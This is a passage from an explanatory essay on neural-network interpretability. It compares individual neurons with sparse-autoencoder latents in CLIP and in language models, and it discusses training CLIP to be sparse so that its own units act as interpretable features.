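Part of the disagreement comes from using "neuron" to mean different things. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, defines a neuron as a hidden unit in the small network that processes each token within a layer. A nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which gives individual units a special status.

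The comparisons for CLIP mostly use entries of token or image vectors rather than hidden units. The neurons that scored 0.01 on MS were entries of the class token or of the final image vector, and Joseph and colleagues' 192 neurons were a quarter of the 768 entries in a token. Nothing in the residual stream gives those entries a special status, so one would expect them to be hard to interpret even if Cammarata is right about hidden units. Bau and colleagues' rotation test supports this distinction. Their network was convolutional, so its individual units did have a special status, and mixing them destroyed most of the matches with labels.

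In the companion paper, switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, raised its loss by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strong activations. The name of Goh and colleagues' Trump neuron in CLIP was much less accurate at low activations. If weak activations do little in CLIP as well, the ones that the name describes poorly may have little effect on the model.

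Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a language model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the alternatives were random passages, which made the task much easier than it was with Gu and colleagues' pairs of similar images. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons had a single function or one that clearly dominated, but accept that some are polysemantic.

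Cammarata, quoted in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, suggests asking what a neuron lets through to the rest of the network. He thinks that whether it has a single meaning is almost the wrong question. Shone and Dunlap (2026) take a similar approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looking at what each neuron contributes to a language model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on two prompts with little in common, one about who wrote the fourth Gospel and one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, but it contributes "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

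A catalogue of top images would miss this kind of unity because it shows only what activates a unit. It would also miss the unity of latents such as Grandien and colleagues' "pool" latent, whose images have little in common except a word. Researchers could study CLIP's hidden units in the same way, by measuring how each one changes the image's similarity to different captions.

A fair comparison of SAE latents and neurons in a vision model would fit an SAE to the activations of one layer, then test both the latents and that layer's neurons with edited images and interventions. It would also have to account for the SAE usually having many more latents than the layer has neurons.

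### Training CLIP to be sparse

Cammarata's most readable vision model is one he trained himself, and Qin and colleagues did something similar with CLIP. In *Sparse CLIP* (ICLR 2026), they train the model to be sparse from the start, so its own units serve as the latents.

A sparse model avoids reconstruction error because its units are the representation itself. The SAEs that Fry and Daujotas trained left 14 and 12 percent of the variance unexplained, and nobody can tell from the latents what was in the missing part.

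It can also make it easier to see whether the model uses a unit. Suppose an image vector has the value 0.8 for koalas and 0.6 for trees, and a caption vector has the value 1 for koalas and zero for everything else. Their cosine similarity is

0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8,

and all of it comes from the koala unit. No separate intervention is necessary to find out how much that unit contributes to the match.

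The names of the units still need the same evidence as the names of latents. The koala unit might respond to eucalyptus trees, and a second training run might divide animals differently. Some of Qin and colleagues' units changed meaning during training, so a name that fits at one stage may be wrong later. Training a new model also doesn't help explain the versions of CLIP already used in chatbots such as LLaVA. To interpret those, researchers have to study the existing neurons or fit an SAE.
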